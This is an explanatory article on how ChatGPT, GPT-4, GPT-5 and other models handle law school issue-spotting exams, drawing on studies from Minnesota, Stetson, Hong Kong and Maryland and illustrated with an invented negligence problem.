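# How well ChatGPT spots legal issues and analyses complex legal problems: the evidence from law schools

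## What is issue spotting, and how do law exams test it?

Issue spotting is the skill of recognising which legal questions a set of facts raises when nobody has named them. Lawyers need it from the first meeting with a client, because clients usually describe what happened rather than ask a legal question. If a tenant complains that the landlord has changed the locks, the lawyer has to see that this may be an unlawful eviction and that, if the tenant's furniture is still inside, there may also be a claim over the furniture. *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, by Barros, Moore and Barros-King, cites a comment on the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct in which the association describes issue spotting as perhaps the most fundamental legal skill.

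American law schools test issue spotting in written exams. Since the end of 2022, law professors have also been giving those exams to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November of that year. Exams are useful for testing it because the problems are usually new, the professor already has a way of grading them, and a whole class of students' answers is available for comparison. ChatGPT's early answers missed many of the issues, and much of the research since then has examined why, and whether later versions do better.

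### From the story to the grade

The classic exam question, which students call an "issue-spotter", opens with a fact pattern, an invented and often long story in which several people do things that might have legal consequences. The story doesn't label the legal issues. *Writing for Law School Exams*, a chapter by Mangan, Hogan and Kadri in a legal writing manual, compares the exercise to pinball, with points for every issue the student hits, and advises students to assume that the professor chose every word with care.

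The call of the question follows the story and tells students what to do with it. A small change in its wording can change the whole task. Delaware Law School's *Success on Law School Examinations* (2026) gives the example of a story that could support claims for negligence and false imprisonment. Students told to discuss all reasonable claims and defences must find both claims, but if they are told to discuss only false imprisonment, the professor has already named the one issue they need to write about.

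Students write the answer in a standard order called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). Mangan and colleagues illustrate it with two neighbours. Arthur knocks on Henry's door. Henry throws it open, hitting Arthur in the face with it, then sees the blood and laughs. The issue is whether Henry committed battery. The rule is that a person commits battery by acting with the intent to cause a harmful or offensive contact and bringing one about. In the application, the student checks the facts against each part of the rule. Arthur's bloody nose shows that the contact was harmful, but intent is uncertain. The laugh may mean that Henry aimed the door at Arthur, or he may have been laughing about something else. The conclusion is that Arthur's claim depends on whether he can prove intent.

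Application is the hard part of IRAC. Delaware Law School tells students to tie each fact to a particular part of the rule, rather than recite the rule and then list some relevant facts, and recommends using the word "because" to make the connection. It also tells them to look for facts that help the other side. Professors typically award points for each element of IRAC, and some give the most for application, since a student can memorise rules without understanding them.

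To grade such essays consistently, a grader can write a rubric, a list of what an answer must contain and how many points each item earns. A rubric cannot work like the key to a multiple-choice test. Nagl (2026) writes in *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade legal answers, that no key could list every acceptable essay and that experts often disagree about these essays even when they have a rubric.

### A worked example

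The exam question below is an invention, and so is its scoring.

> Petra is reading a message on her phone as she walks down an aisle of Halloran's, a supermarket. A bottle of cooking oil broke in the aisle forty minutes ago. Owen, a cleaner employed by Halloran's, stood a yellow warning sign beside the puddle and went on his break, meaning to mop up afterwards. The sign has since fallen flat. Petra slips on the oil and breaks her wrist. At the hospital, a doctor advises her to wear a cast. Petra finds casts uncomfortable and goes home without one. The bone heals crookedly and she needs an operation. Discuss the legal issues.

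This problem is about negligence, the branch of law that deals with careless harm. To win, Petra must show that Halloran's owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her a loss. The story raises four issues without using any of those words. The rules in the table are simplified versions of ordinary American law.

| Issue | Rule | Facts to apply, for and against |
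|---|---|---|
| Did the shop breach its duty of care? | A shop must take reasonable care to protect customers from dangers on its floor that it knows about or ought to know about. | An employee knew of the oil and nobody mopped it up for forty minutes. But he did put out a sign, which may have fallen only a moment before. |
| Is the shop liable for its cleaner? | An employer is liable for harm that an employee carelessly causes in the course of the job. | Dealing with spills was Owen's job. But he was on his break when Petra fell. |
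| Was Petra careless herself? | In most states a court reduces the victim's compensation by her own share of the blame. | She was looking at her phone. But shoppers do not watch the floor at every step, and the sign lay flat. |
| Did Petra fail to limit the harm? | A victim cannot recover for harm that she could have avoided by taking reasonable steps after the injury. | She refused the cast and then needed an operation. But the shop would have to show that a cast would have prevented it. |

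The issue involving the cleaner is easy to miss. A student who writes "Halloran's left oil on the floor" has treated the shop as a single person, and may never notice that Owen left it or ask why his employer should pay. The issue involving the cast is easy to miss because it comes up after the accident. Delaware Law School advises students to cross off each fact as they use it and, if one is left over, to ask whether it belongs to an issue they haven't seen. A student who wrote only about the slippery floor would have the doctor's advice left over.

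Suppose each issue is worth 5 points: 1 for spotting it, 1 for stating the rule, 2 for applying it and 1 for the conclusion. The whole question is then worth 20 points.

One student writes an excellent essay on the shop's breach of duty. She sets out the rule, weighs the forty minutes against the sign, considers when the sign might have fallen and reaches a sensible conclusion. But she says nothing about Owen's employment, the phone or the cast, so she earns only 5 of 20 points. She loses so many because a student who misses an issue also misses the points for stating its rule and applying it, as Garton explains in *What is Issue Spotting (a.k.a. the I in IRAC)?*.

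Another student spots all four issues and states all four rules correctly, but never applies them. On the first issue he writes that a shop must take reasonable care, that there was oil on the floor and that Halloran's is therefore liable. He needed a sentence such as "Halloran's fell short of reasonable care because Owen knew about the oil and left customers with only a folding sign to protect them." He earns 2 points on each issue, for a total of 8 out of 20. His conclusions earn no points if the grader follows the common practice, described by Delaware Law School, of giving no credit for a conclusion that does not follow from the reasoning before it.

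Both students know some law, and both essays might read well. Professors who graded ChatGPT's early answers complained of both faults, saying that it missed issues and applied the rules thinly. A third student who writes a duller essay, but finds three of the issues, states the rules, partly applies each one and draws a fair conclusion, would earn 4 points per issue and beat both of them with 12.

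### Questions that give the issue away

Any words in a question that name the legal issue, or point towards it, are a cue. Barros and colleagues call this "prompting". They showed how few words a cue needs by rewording questions from a property law exam without changing the facts. In one question, a house burns after the buyer has signed the contract but before she has taken ownership. The open version asks the reader to discuss the legal issues. A second version adds the phrase "risk of loss", which narrows the problem to who must bear the cost of the fire. A third names the doctrine that governs the answer, equitable conversion, which treats the buyer as the owner from the moment of signing.

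Petra's professor could do the same. "Discuss whether Petra can recover the cost of her operation" would prompt most students to reread the facts about the cast. "Explain how the duty to limit one's losses applies to Petra" would leave nothing to spot. The cue directly helps with only the one point for spotting the issue, but it also gives students a chance to earn the other four. A student who wrote only about the shop's breach could earn up to 15 more points if the question named the remaining issues.

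The story itself can also contain cues. Barros and colleagues suggest that legal vocabulary probably helps a chatbot even when it only describes events, as when an exam uses "domiciled" instead of "lived in". Halloran's story would be easier if it said that Owen was "acting within the scope of his employment".

Multiple-choice questions give even more help, because they list the possible answers. In the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, each option typically pairs a result with a reason. An option for Petra's case might be "No, because she failed to take reasonable steps to limit her injury". A candidate who would never have thought about the cast then only has to judge whether that reason is a good one. Nagl notes that multiple-choice formats give more reliable scores than essays. This is partly because they leave out the step of reading a bare story and working out which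 legal issues it raises, so a high score is weak evidence that a student or a chatbot can do that step alone.

### Grading on a curve

Many American law schools grade on a curve, so the letter grade for a score of 12 out of 20 depends on how the rest of the class did. The University of Texas law school's *General Information* sets the average grade for a first-year class between 3.25 and 3.35, on a scale where a B+ counts as 3.30 and an A as 4.0. In large first-year sections, between 30 and 40 per cent of grades must be in the A range, and at least 15 per cent must be B- or lower. Petra's third student could get an A if most of her classmates scored 8, and a B- if most of them scored 15.

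On a curve, a chatbot's grade depends on how its answer compares with the students' answers. At a school with rules like these, the average is a B+, so a chatbot that earns one has written an average answer for that class, and a B is below average. The same answer might earn a different grade at another school, against other students. Many of the studies also use blind grading, in which the professor does not know who or what wrote each paper. Without it, a professor's opinion of chatbots could affect the marks.

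### The models behind ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a computer program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on the prompt, which is the exam question plus any instructions the user adds, so a cue in the prompt can matter a great deal. Because it works this way, the model can also give different answers to the same question, and it can state as fact a rule or court case that does not exist, which researchers call a hallucination.

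A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, and they can produce a long internal chain of thought before replying. This is loosely comparable to planning time in an exam, for which Delaware Law School suggests students use a fifth of the minutes for each essay. Such models might do better on issue-spotters because they can go back over the facts before committing to an answer.

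The law exam studies tested these OpenAI models:

| Model | Released | Type | Law exam tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first version | 30 November 2022 | Language model | From December 2022 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Language model | Several, including Stetson University in August 2024 |
| GPT-4-turbo | November 2023 | Language model | University of Maryland, around the end of 2023 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Reasoning model | University of Maryland, spring 2025 |
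| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Quick and reasoning modes | Stetson University, August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Reasoning model | University of Maryland, spring 2026 |

Barros and colleagues ran the Stetson tests. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reported the Maryland professors' results for GPT-4-turbo and o3, and TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reported their repeat with GPT-5.5. The Maryland series comes closest to a consistent measure of change because the same group of professors kept testing models on their own final exams and graded o3 on the same curve as the students.

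The model behind ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in users when it was released. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, little more than six months later. A professor who typed the same question into ChatGPT in 2023 and again in 2026 was testing two different systems, so a grade for "ChatGPT" means little without the model and the date.

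OpenAI has released stronger models since the last of these tests. It released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *Changelog*), GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

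## How did ChatGPT do on its first law school exams?

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Jonathan Choi, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had it take four of his school's final exams. He and his colleagues had been emailing about the chatbot just before the autumn 2022 finals, and he asked them to join an experiment, according to Nelson's *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment*. Kristin Hickman, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz agreed to grade its answers among their students' papers. *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT averaged a C+.

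News outlets around the world covered the result, under headlines such as The Star's *ChatGPT bot passes US law school exam* (2023). ChatGPT passed but finished at or near the bottom of every class. Those grades are now out of date, since OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s on University of Maryland finals in spring 2025, as The Faculty Lounge reported. The Minnesota professors also recorded where the essays went wrong, and later studies tried to explain those errors.

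### An extra paper in the pile

The exams were the real finals in Constitutional Law (a course on federalism and the separation of powers), Employee Benefits, Taxation and Torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Together they had 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions. Choi generated all the answers with the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT. He pasted in each question with a standard set of instructions, copied the reply without improving it, and formatted it to look like a student's paper.

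Hickman, Monahan and Schwarcz then graded ChatGPT's exams mixed in with the students', in their usual way and without knowing which were the chatbot's. Afterwards they removed ChatGPT's exams and recalculated the curve so that no student's grade was affected. The exception was Taxation, which Choi handled himself because it was entirely multiple choice and required no judgment to grade.

The blinding was imperfect. Choi wrote on Twitter that two of the three graders had correctly guessed which paper was the chatbot's, because its grammar was perfect and it was somewhat repetitive, The Star reported. It is hard to say whether this would have raised or lowered the grades. The blinding was still better than in Hargreaves (2023), *‘Words are Flowing Out Like Endless Rain Into a Paper Cup’*, which ran 24 law exams from the Chinese University of Hong Kong through ChatGPT a few weeks later. Those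 graders knew they were reading a machine's work, and some told Hargreaves beforehand that they hoped it would fail.

### What Choi typed

Choi did not tailor the prompts to individual questions. For the essays, he included the style instruction "Academic tone. Concise writing, postgraduate level." This worked better than telling ChatGPT that it was a constitutional law professor or a partner at an employee benefits firm. He also left out "please" and "thank you", because the answers were better without them. If an exam had a word limit, he gave ChatGPT a range to aim for, because it missed exact targets and sometimes wrote far too little when given only a maximum.

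Constitutional Law was the only exam that required citations, so for that exam he added: "Refer to relevant court cases. Do not fabricate court cases." If a question called for cases from the course, he listed their names. For Employee Benefits, he asked for references to the relevant sections of ERISA, the federal statute governing private employers' pension and health plans, and again told ChatGPT not to make any up.

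Choi had ChatGPT write the longer essays in pieces. He first asked for an introduction and a table of contents, then for each section by its title. Without this plan, the answers tended to meander. A language model can refer to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when a fact pattern was very long, he pasted it in and told ChatGPT to summarise it before starting on the essay.

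These two workarounds probably made the essays more coherent, but they may also have made issues harder to find. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that summarising reduced the factual detail in the answers, and on an issue-spotter a single detail can raise a separate issue. If a summary of Petra's fall left out the doctor's advice, the essay would miss the question of whether she failed to limit the harm. A table of contents fixes the essay's topics before any analysis has begun, so an issue that is not on the list never gets a section.

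Choi compared three kinds of prompt for the multiple-choice questions. The simplest asked for one letter, another also asked ChatGPT to explain its reasoning, and the third asked for its top three choices in order. Earlier researchers had reported good results with the last two. At Minnesota, ChatGPT answered 51 of 95 questions correctly with the simple prompt, 44 when asked to explain its reasoning and 47 when asked to rank its choices. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The professors used the simple prompt for the final grades.

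### Near the bottom of every class

| Exam | Multiple-choice answers right | Essays | Grade | Rank in class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | 21 of 25 | Yes | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | None set | Yes | B- | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | 24 of 60 | No | C- | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | 6 of 10 | Yes | C- | 75th of 75 |

On the usual four-point scale, these grades average about 2.3, which is a C+. Minnesota puts students with an average of 2.6 or lower on academic probation, so a student with ChatGPT's grades would have stayed in law school on probation. Hickman urged caution about calling this a pass, telling Nelson that ChatGPT "did acceptably but not well" and that failing grades are uncommon at top law schools.

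The ranks are more informative than the letter grades, because the professors curved each course to an average of about B+ and rarely gave a D or an F, so a C- was already close to the lowest grade anyone was likely to get. But ChatGPT was ranked against unusually strong students. Ninety-nine per cent of Minnesota's 2022 graduates passed the bar exam at the first attempt, the second-highest rate in the country.

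The Taxation grade is the weakest evidence about legal analysis, because much of that exam was arithmetic. ChatGPT got only 8 of the 29 mathematical questions right, about what it would have scored by guessing among four options. It got 16 of the other 31 right, roughly twice the guessing rate. The grades other than Taxation average just under 2.5, which is still low enough for probation.

ChatGPT's essays placed it on average at the 17th percentile, ahead of about 17 per cent of the students, and its multiple-choice answers placed it at the 7th. Choi was not surprised by the gap. He told TCB, in *ChatGPT Took U of M Law School Exams. It Got a C+*, that language models learn to imitate the text people write, such as blog posts and essays, and that OpenAI had not fine-tuned ChatGPT for multiple choice. The Taxation exam, where the mathematics lowered its score, also counted for a third of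 the multiple-choice average.

These percentiles compare ChatGPT with students, who also benefit from seeing the possible answers, so they don't show that multiple-choice questions were harder for it than essays. In absolute terms, ChatGPT did better on the Constitutional Law exam's multiple-choice questions than on its issue-spotter. It answered 21 of the 25 multiple-choice questions correctly, when guessing among five options would have given about 5. In the issue-spotter, which gave no options, it clearly identified one issue out of five.

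### Accurate rules in clean prose

A lack of legal knowledge does not fully explain the missed issues. Choi and colleagues found that ChatGPT was good at summarising legal doctrines and reciting the facts and holdings of cases. On a Torts question about a homeowner whose dangerous Halloween decoration injured a trick-or-treater, it listed the standard elements of negligence and then, without a cue, added a property owner's more specific duty to keep the place reasonably safe for people who have permission to be there.

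It did just as well with the rules of more technical subjects. In Employee Benefits, it gave a solid explanation of ERISA's notoriously difficult preemption provision, which determines when the federal statute overrides state law, and cited the statute's wording and Supreme Court cases. It also beat the class average on a short question about the transactions that ERISA prohibits.

The writing had no typos or grammatical errors, and the organisation was clear, if formulaic. An answer about a dangerous product, for example, covered defective design, defective warning and battery separately, then compensatory and punitive damages, and finally the exam's question, whether the court should grant the defendants' motions to dismiss. Choi's section-by-section prompting may partly explain this structure.

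ChatGPT also invented few facts or cases, although it already had a reputation for doing so. The professors suggest this was because they had told it in the prompts not to fabricate cases and, where a question required it, had supplied a list to work from. The subject may also have helped, since much has been written about American constitutional cases. In Hong Kong, where far less of the law is freely available online in English, Hargreaves found that ChatGPT made up cases and gave them believable local names. The Minnesota result is therefore weak evidence about how often it would invent cases in other areas of law.

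### One issue out of five

ChatGPT did best in Constitutional Law, but it found only one of the five issues in that exam's issue-spotter. Like the student who wrote only about Petra's slippery floor, it could not earn points for the issues it missed.

In Torts, ChatGPT failed to identify distinct theories of negligence that the facts raised. One accident can support several theories, each based on a different careless act. Petra's lawyer could argue that Halloran's was careless because nobody mopped up the oil, and separately that it was careless to rely on a sign that falls over. Each theory depends on different facts, so a student who treats them as one will usually leave some facts unused.

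ChatGPT made two other kinds of mistake on the Employee Benefits exam. A long essay question asked about remedies under ERISA, and the main issue was whether the statute allowed the remedy being sought. ChatGPT never discussed that issue, and instead wrote about ERISA claims that did not fit the facts and about a state-law claim well outside the course.

A short question in the same exam was about the right to stay on an employer's health plan. ERISA's rules on continuing coverage apply only to employers above a certain size, and this employer was too small. ChatGPT missed this issue, which the professors considered relatively easy to spot. In legal practice this would be a serious error, because a lawyer could tell a client that they have a right they don't have.

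Even when ChatGPT found the issue, it often did not apply the law to the facts. In one Torts answer, it correctly wrote that liability would depend on whether the defendant's actions caused the injury, but it did not ask whether the facts suggested that they had. In Constitutional Law, it recognised an issue under the Appointments Clause, which governs who may appoint federal officers, and cited some of the right cases. It did not state the legal standards, say which facts raised the issue or reach a conclusion. On that exam it tended to offer only a sentence or two about a case with similar facts. Choi and colleagues call this lack of detailed application one of the biggest problems with the essays and one of the reasons for the poor results in both courses.

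ChatGPT also sometimes missed the points for a conclusion because, when the facts supported competing readings, it did not argue for the most plausible one. In Arthur's case, such an answer would note only that Henry's laugh was ambiguous, while a good student would say which reading is more likely and why. The professors suspect that this came from OpenAI's training, in which human raters scored the model's answers, partly to discourage strong pronouncements.

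ChatGPT also lost marks for using material from outside the course. Its Constitutional Law essay raised procedural due process and the takings clause (which limits the government's power to take private property). Both are prominent topics in constitutional law, but this course had not covered them. When Choi supplied a list of cases by name, ChatGPT relied heavily on a different case that shared a name with one on the list. Asked in Torts to criticize cases from the standpoint of law and economics, it mentioned economics but left out central ideas of law and economics, such as placing liability on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost.

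These errors are easier to excuse than the missed issues. The students had taken a semester of classes and knew what their professor cared about, while ChatGPT had only the exam question and a few lines of instructions. A practising lawyer might even want to hear about due process if the facts raised it. But the question contained the facts that raised the issues ChatGPT missed. Researchers later used GPT-4 to investigate why a model would overlook an issue when it seemed to know the relevant law.

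ChatGPT matched or beat the average student on some essay questions but scored close to zero on others, often the worst mark in the class. These low scores were particularly likely when a question depended on specific cases or theories from the course.

### Could it have done better?

Choi and colleagues thought that ChatGPT could do better with better prompts. They had used generic ones, whereas a student who wanted to cheat could prepare prompts for a particular course in advance, ask for short passages on particular issues and then add whatever the chatbot had missed. They also had not told ChatGPT to use IRAC. It followed something like that structure in Torts but not in Constitutional Law, where its answers badly needed it. They warned that their sample was too small to support confident claims about which prompts worked best, though ChatGPT seemed to them to do better on the exams that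 asked for references.

Later work by two of the four supports their suspicion about prompts, at least for a stronger model. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that GPT-4 performed like a mediocre student with basic prompts but outperformed the average student with the best prompts.

Other law teachers ran less rigorous trials at about the same time. Ioannis Glinavos of the University of Westminster gave ChatGPT sample contract law questions from a textbook and put its mark at around 45 per cent, a bare pass, according to Legal Cheek's *Westminster Uni academic uses ChatGPT to pass contract law exam* (2023). He thought that it identified the right issues but struggled with analysis and authority. The Minnesota professors also found it weak at applying the law, but unlike him they found it weak at spotting issues. His questions were available online, so they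 were a weaker test than unseen finals.

The Hong Kong results were closer to Minnesota's. ChatGPT failed 10 of the 24 exams, most of which asked students to apply specific local laws to long fictional scenarios. The only three on which it came near an A consisted entirely of essays on broad topics. Its lack of knowledge of Hong Kong law explains many of the failures, but probably not the one in Public International Law, since its training data is likely to have included plenty of material on that subject. Hargreaves attributes that failure to the difficulty of spotting and analysing narrow legal issues in a long, artificial scenario that never mentioned the relevant legal instruments.

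## Why did GPT-4 miss legal issues that it could discuss once they were named?

Much depended on whether the question named the relevant rule. In August 2024, Barros and colleagues gave GPT-4 three problems from a property law exam and asked it to discuss the legal issues. It missed a central issue in each. When they named the missing rule in the question, GPT-4 could state the rule each time but still reached a wrong conclusion in two of the three problems, so the missing name cannot fully explain its errors.

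The Minnesota exams left this question open because the professors worded each essay prompt only one way and could not tell whether different wording would have led ChatGPT to discuss the law it missed. The Stetson tests varied the wording.

### The same facts, asked three ways

The problems came from Stetson's spring 2024 exam in first-year Property Law, which tells one long story and asks students to discuss the issues it raises. The researchers took three paragraphs of the story and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time. They began with an open question, then added a general cue, and finally named the doctrine.

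| Problem | Open question | General cue | Doctrine named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driveway | Missed the rule | Missed the rule | Stated the rule, then reached the wrong result |
| House fire | Missed the rule | Listed the rule among five points without choosing it | Good answer |
| Satellite dishes | Missed one of two issues | Missed the same issue | Discussed both, with a wrong result on one |

Working on one paragraph at a time should have made the task easier, because GPT-4 did not have to find the relevant facts among pages of others or rely on a summary, as ChatGPT sometimes did at Minnesota. The length of the story therefore cannot explain these misses.

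The researchers judged the answers themselves, knowing that GPT-4 had written them, and report no student scores for comparison. They also give only one GPT-4 answer to each question. But they print every answer in full, so readers can check their judgments.

### A driveway for the neighbour

Beth owns a plot called Whiteacre, and Abe owns the plot next door, Blackacre. Beth sells Whiteacre to Carl. In the deed transferring the land, she reserves for Abe an easement, or right, to drive across Whiteacre to the road. Years later Abe and Carl quarrel, and Carl blocks the driveway and argues that Abe never had a valid easement.

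Carl is right in most American states because Abe is neither the seller nor the buyer. A seller may reserve an easement for herself, but those states follow the rule against reservations in third persons, under which she cannot use the deed to reserve one for someone outside the sale.

GPT-4's answer to the open question had five headings: how an easement comes into being, whether the deed's language was clear, what the parties intended, whether the easement binds later owners, and what Abe could ask a court to do. All of these can matter in an easement dispute, but none of them covers whether Beth could reserve a right for Abe. Barros and colleagues call this kind of answer a laundry list and would have failed it.

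The general cue was to explain "whether and why" the easement was valid. GPT-4 replied that it appeared valid because the deed was explicit, described the driveway and showed what the parties intended. The cue may have made this answer worse, because asking why an easement is valid invites reasons in its favour.

For the last version, the researchers added seven words, "rule against reservations in a third person". GPT-4 now explained the rule correctly and noted that Abe's easement would normally break it, but then argued that an exception applied. It reasoned that, because Abe's land lay next to Whiteacre, the easement might benefit land that Beth had kept or that had passed to Carl. But Beth and Carl are the past and present owners of Whiteacre, the plot that the driveway crosses, so the easement burdens their land and benefits only Abe's. GPT-4 concluded that the easement was valid. Barros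 and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up a false rule or misapplied a true one.

### A promise about satellite dishes

Greg, Lucy and Nelson live side by side at 12, 14 and 16 South Street. In 2019 they sign a promise that none of them will ever put up a satellite dish. They record it with the county and intend it to bind future owners, which makes it what lawyers call a covenant. Lucy buys number 16 from Nelson in 2020 and sells it to Terri in 2022. Between those two sales, Dean buys number 12 from Greg. When Dean and Terri put up dishes, Lucy sues them both for money and a court order to take the dishes down.

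Lucy owned both 14 and 16 for two years. Under the doctrine of merger, a covenant between two plots can end when the same person comes to own both, and it does not revive automatically when she sells one. Lucy can still sue Dean, but she probably cannot enforce the covenant against Terri.

Lucy has a smaller problem in getting damages as well as an order, because she must show privity, a legal link between the people involved. A minority of states require horizontal privity, which means that the neighbours must have made their promise as part of a transfer of land. They already owned their houses when they made it, so they don't meet this requirement.

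GPT-4's first answer included Lucy's purchase of number 16 but misapplied it. According to the answer, the purchase created privity between Lucy and Nelson, which allowed her to enforce the promise against later buyers of number 16. In fact, the purchase probably ended the promise. A general cue about whether the covenants were enforceable changed little in GPT-4's analysis.

The final version named every doctrine, including merger and both kinds of privity, and asked GPT-4 to say in detail whether each element was met. GPT-4 gave a much fuller answer. It stated the doctrine of merger and applied it to Lucy's purchase, but then wrongly said that her sale to Terri had revived the promise. It also said that the neighbours had horizontal privity because they had all agreed to the covenant. Barros and colleagues correct this in a footnote, explaining that an agreement is not enough without a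 transfer of land.

### The house fire

In the remaining problem, a house burned between contract and sale. Under the doctrine of equitable conversion, the buyer normally bears the loss unless the contract says otherwise. GPT-4's open answer discussed disclosure, insurance and renegotiation but not this doctrine.

When the question asked who bore the "risk of loss", GPT-4 listed equitable conversion third among five points, just after writing that in many states the seller bears the risk until closing. It did not say which of the two rules decided the case. When the question named equitable conversion, GPT-4 explained the doctrine, applied it to Anna and Juliet, and concluded that Juliet would generally bear the loss.

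### GPT-5 on the same problems

In August 2025, Barros and colleagues gave GPT-5 the three open questions, and it found the main issues in all of them without a cue. On the house fire question, it explained equitable conversion and the statute some states have adopted to leave the risk with the seller.

On the driveway issue, GPT-5 identified the rule under another name, the "stranger to the deed" rule, and wrote that many modern courts reject it and that the outcome depends on the state. It did not mention that the rule is still the majority position, which would matter a great deal to Carl.

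GPT-5's answer on the satellite dishes recognised that Lucy's ownership of both plots might have ended the promise between them, and that selling one would not revive it. It concluded that Dean was probably bound and Terri probably not. Barros and colleagues call this a "quite good answer", apart from an omission about notice. But GPT-5 also wrote that horizontal privity was satisfied because the neighbours had made a mutual covenant at the same time. Barros and colleagues had corrected essentially the same mistake in GPT-4's answer, but they did not remark on it here. In a state that requires horizontal privity, Lucy could get an order against Dean but no damages, whereas GPT-5 concluded that she might get both.

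The researchers then ran the same question again and got a much worse answer. GPT-5 correctly noted that Lucy had owned both 14 and 16, but said that after selling 16 she owned nothing on the street, when she still owned 14. From this mistake it concluded that she probably had no right to sue anyone. GPT-5 did not mention merger in this second answer.

If GPT-5 could find an issue in one run and miss it in the next, GPT-4's answers might vary too. A single answer from GPT-4 therefore shows that it could miss an issue, but not how often it would.

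### Dependence on cues

The tests best support the explanation that GPT-4's answers depended on how the question was asked, because the researchers changed the question and left the facts alone. Barros and colleagues think the cause is how a language model predicts text. On this view, a bare story about an easement leads to the usual checklist for easements, while the name of a doctrine leads to an explanation of that doctrine. This fits the answers, but the tests did not look inside the model.

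The house fire problem fits this explanation best, because naming the doctrine was enough to get a good answer. But a cue had to be specific to help much, and in the other two problems the general cue barely changed the result. Technical words in the story did not reliably help either. Beth's deed used "reserving", which should make a property lawyer think of the rule about third persons, but GPT-4 described the easement as an express grant.

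But cues help students as well. Barros and colleagues say the issues would be clear to a law student, but without student scores, the tests cannot show how much more GPT-4 relied on cues than people do. The last question about the dishes also told GPT-4 to go through every element in detail, and that instruction alone may have improved the answer.

A larger study with newer models found a similar pattern. *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could identify the disputed issues in 430 Chinese civil cases that legal experts had annotated. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses an issue or adds a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 with a plain request and 0.48 when given general guidance on what a disputed issue is and how to reason about one. It scored 0.63 when it was instead given five candidate issues from an expert-written collection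 of issues common in that type of case.

All eight models did worse with the general guidance and better with the candidate issues, though some of the differences were tiny. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest score without help, gained only about 0.01 from the candidates. The models read reconstructed versions of each side's claims and defences, which already showed what the parties disagreed about, rather than a bare story. Another language model scored their answers.

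Even when a question names the issue, the model still has to find the right law, as it did in the house fire when the question said only "risk of loss". *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this using Chinese judgments. Each prompt gave the issue and the side to argue but left out the laws the court had relied on. Across 28 model versions, the average score was 66.9 out of 100 for choice of legal authority and 72.6 for validity of argument. Practising lawyers who reviewed a sample also gave the choice of authority lower marks. Their scores for individual answers agreed only weakly with the automatic ones, so the gap is better evidence than the exact figures.

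### Less common doctrines

Barros and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4's training data contained too little about some of the rules. They base this partly on its answers to 98 multiple-choice questions from a Property Law course. GPT-4 got 54 right, or 55 per cent, which would have been an extremely low score in the course. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, got 62 right in January 2025, and GPT-5 got 92 that August.

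GPT-4 seemed to do better on common or basic topics. It could usually identify the interests that a simple transfer of land creates, but it struggled with the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult limit on how far into the future an owner can control property. It also struggled with the rule against reservations in third persons and with horizontal privity, even when it was given the possible answers. It had misapplied the same two doctrines in the essays.

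But the pattern is inconsistent, because GPT-4 also got simple landlord and tenant questions and basic questions about co-owners' rights wrong. The researchers give no scores by topic and did not measure how often each doctrine appears in legal writing. They note that the "less common" doctrines are not rare, since property courses commonly teach them and the bar exam's subject outlines list them. They hesitate to say why GPT-4 did so badly.

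GPT-4 must have learned something about these doctrines, because it could state them correctly when asked. But a model may have stored information and still fail to produce it when asked about it from an unfamiliar direction. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and asking it to supply the missing part. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage, in two wordings and from both directions.

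GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most popular ones, but it could recall only 63 per cent of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85 per cent of the popular ones.

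Models also had more trouble recalling facts in one direction than in the other. A model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first concert, yet fail to name the band when given the club. This disadvantage disappeared when models could choose from a list. Law books tend to state a doctrine and then give examples, whereas in an issue-spotter the reader starts with the example and must find the doctrine. The same difficulty may explain GPT-4's trouble with the house fire, but that is conjecture, because Calderon and colleagues tested neither GPT-4 nor law, and single facts are much simpler than legal problems.

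### Plain error

GPT-4 made some mistakes even when it had both the issue and the rule. The clearest examples are the multiple-choice questions on adverse possession, by which someone who occupies land for long enough can become its owner. GPT-4 did well on the basic questions but struggled to apply a statute, included in the question, on how the rules change if the original owner has a disability.

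GPT-4 also gave the false exception in the driveway answer and the revived promise in the satellite-dish answer after the question had named the doctrine. The tests clearly support error as an explanation for these wrong conclusions, but error does not explain why the earlier answers left the doctrines out. GPT-4 can both miss a doctrine and get it wrong once it is named, and fixing one weakness does not fix the other.

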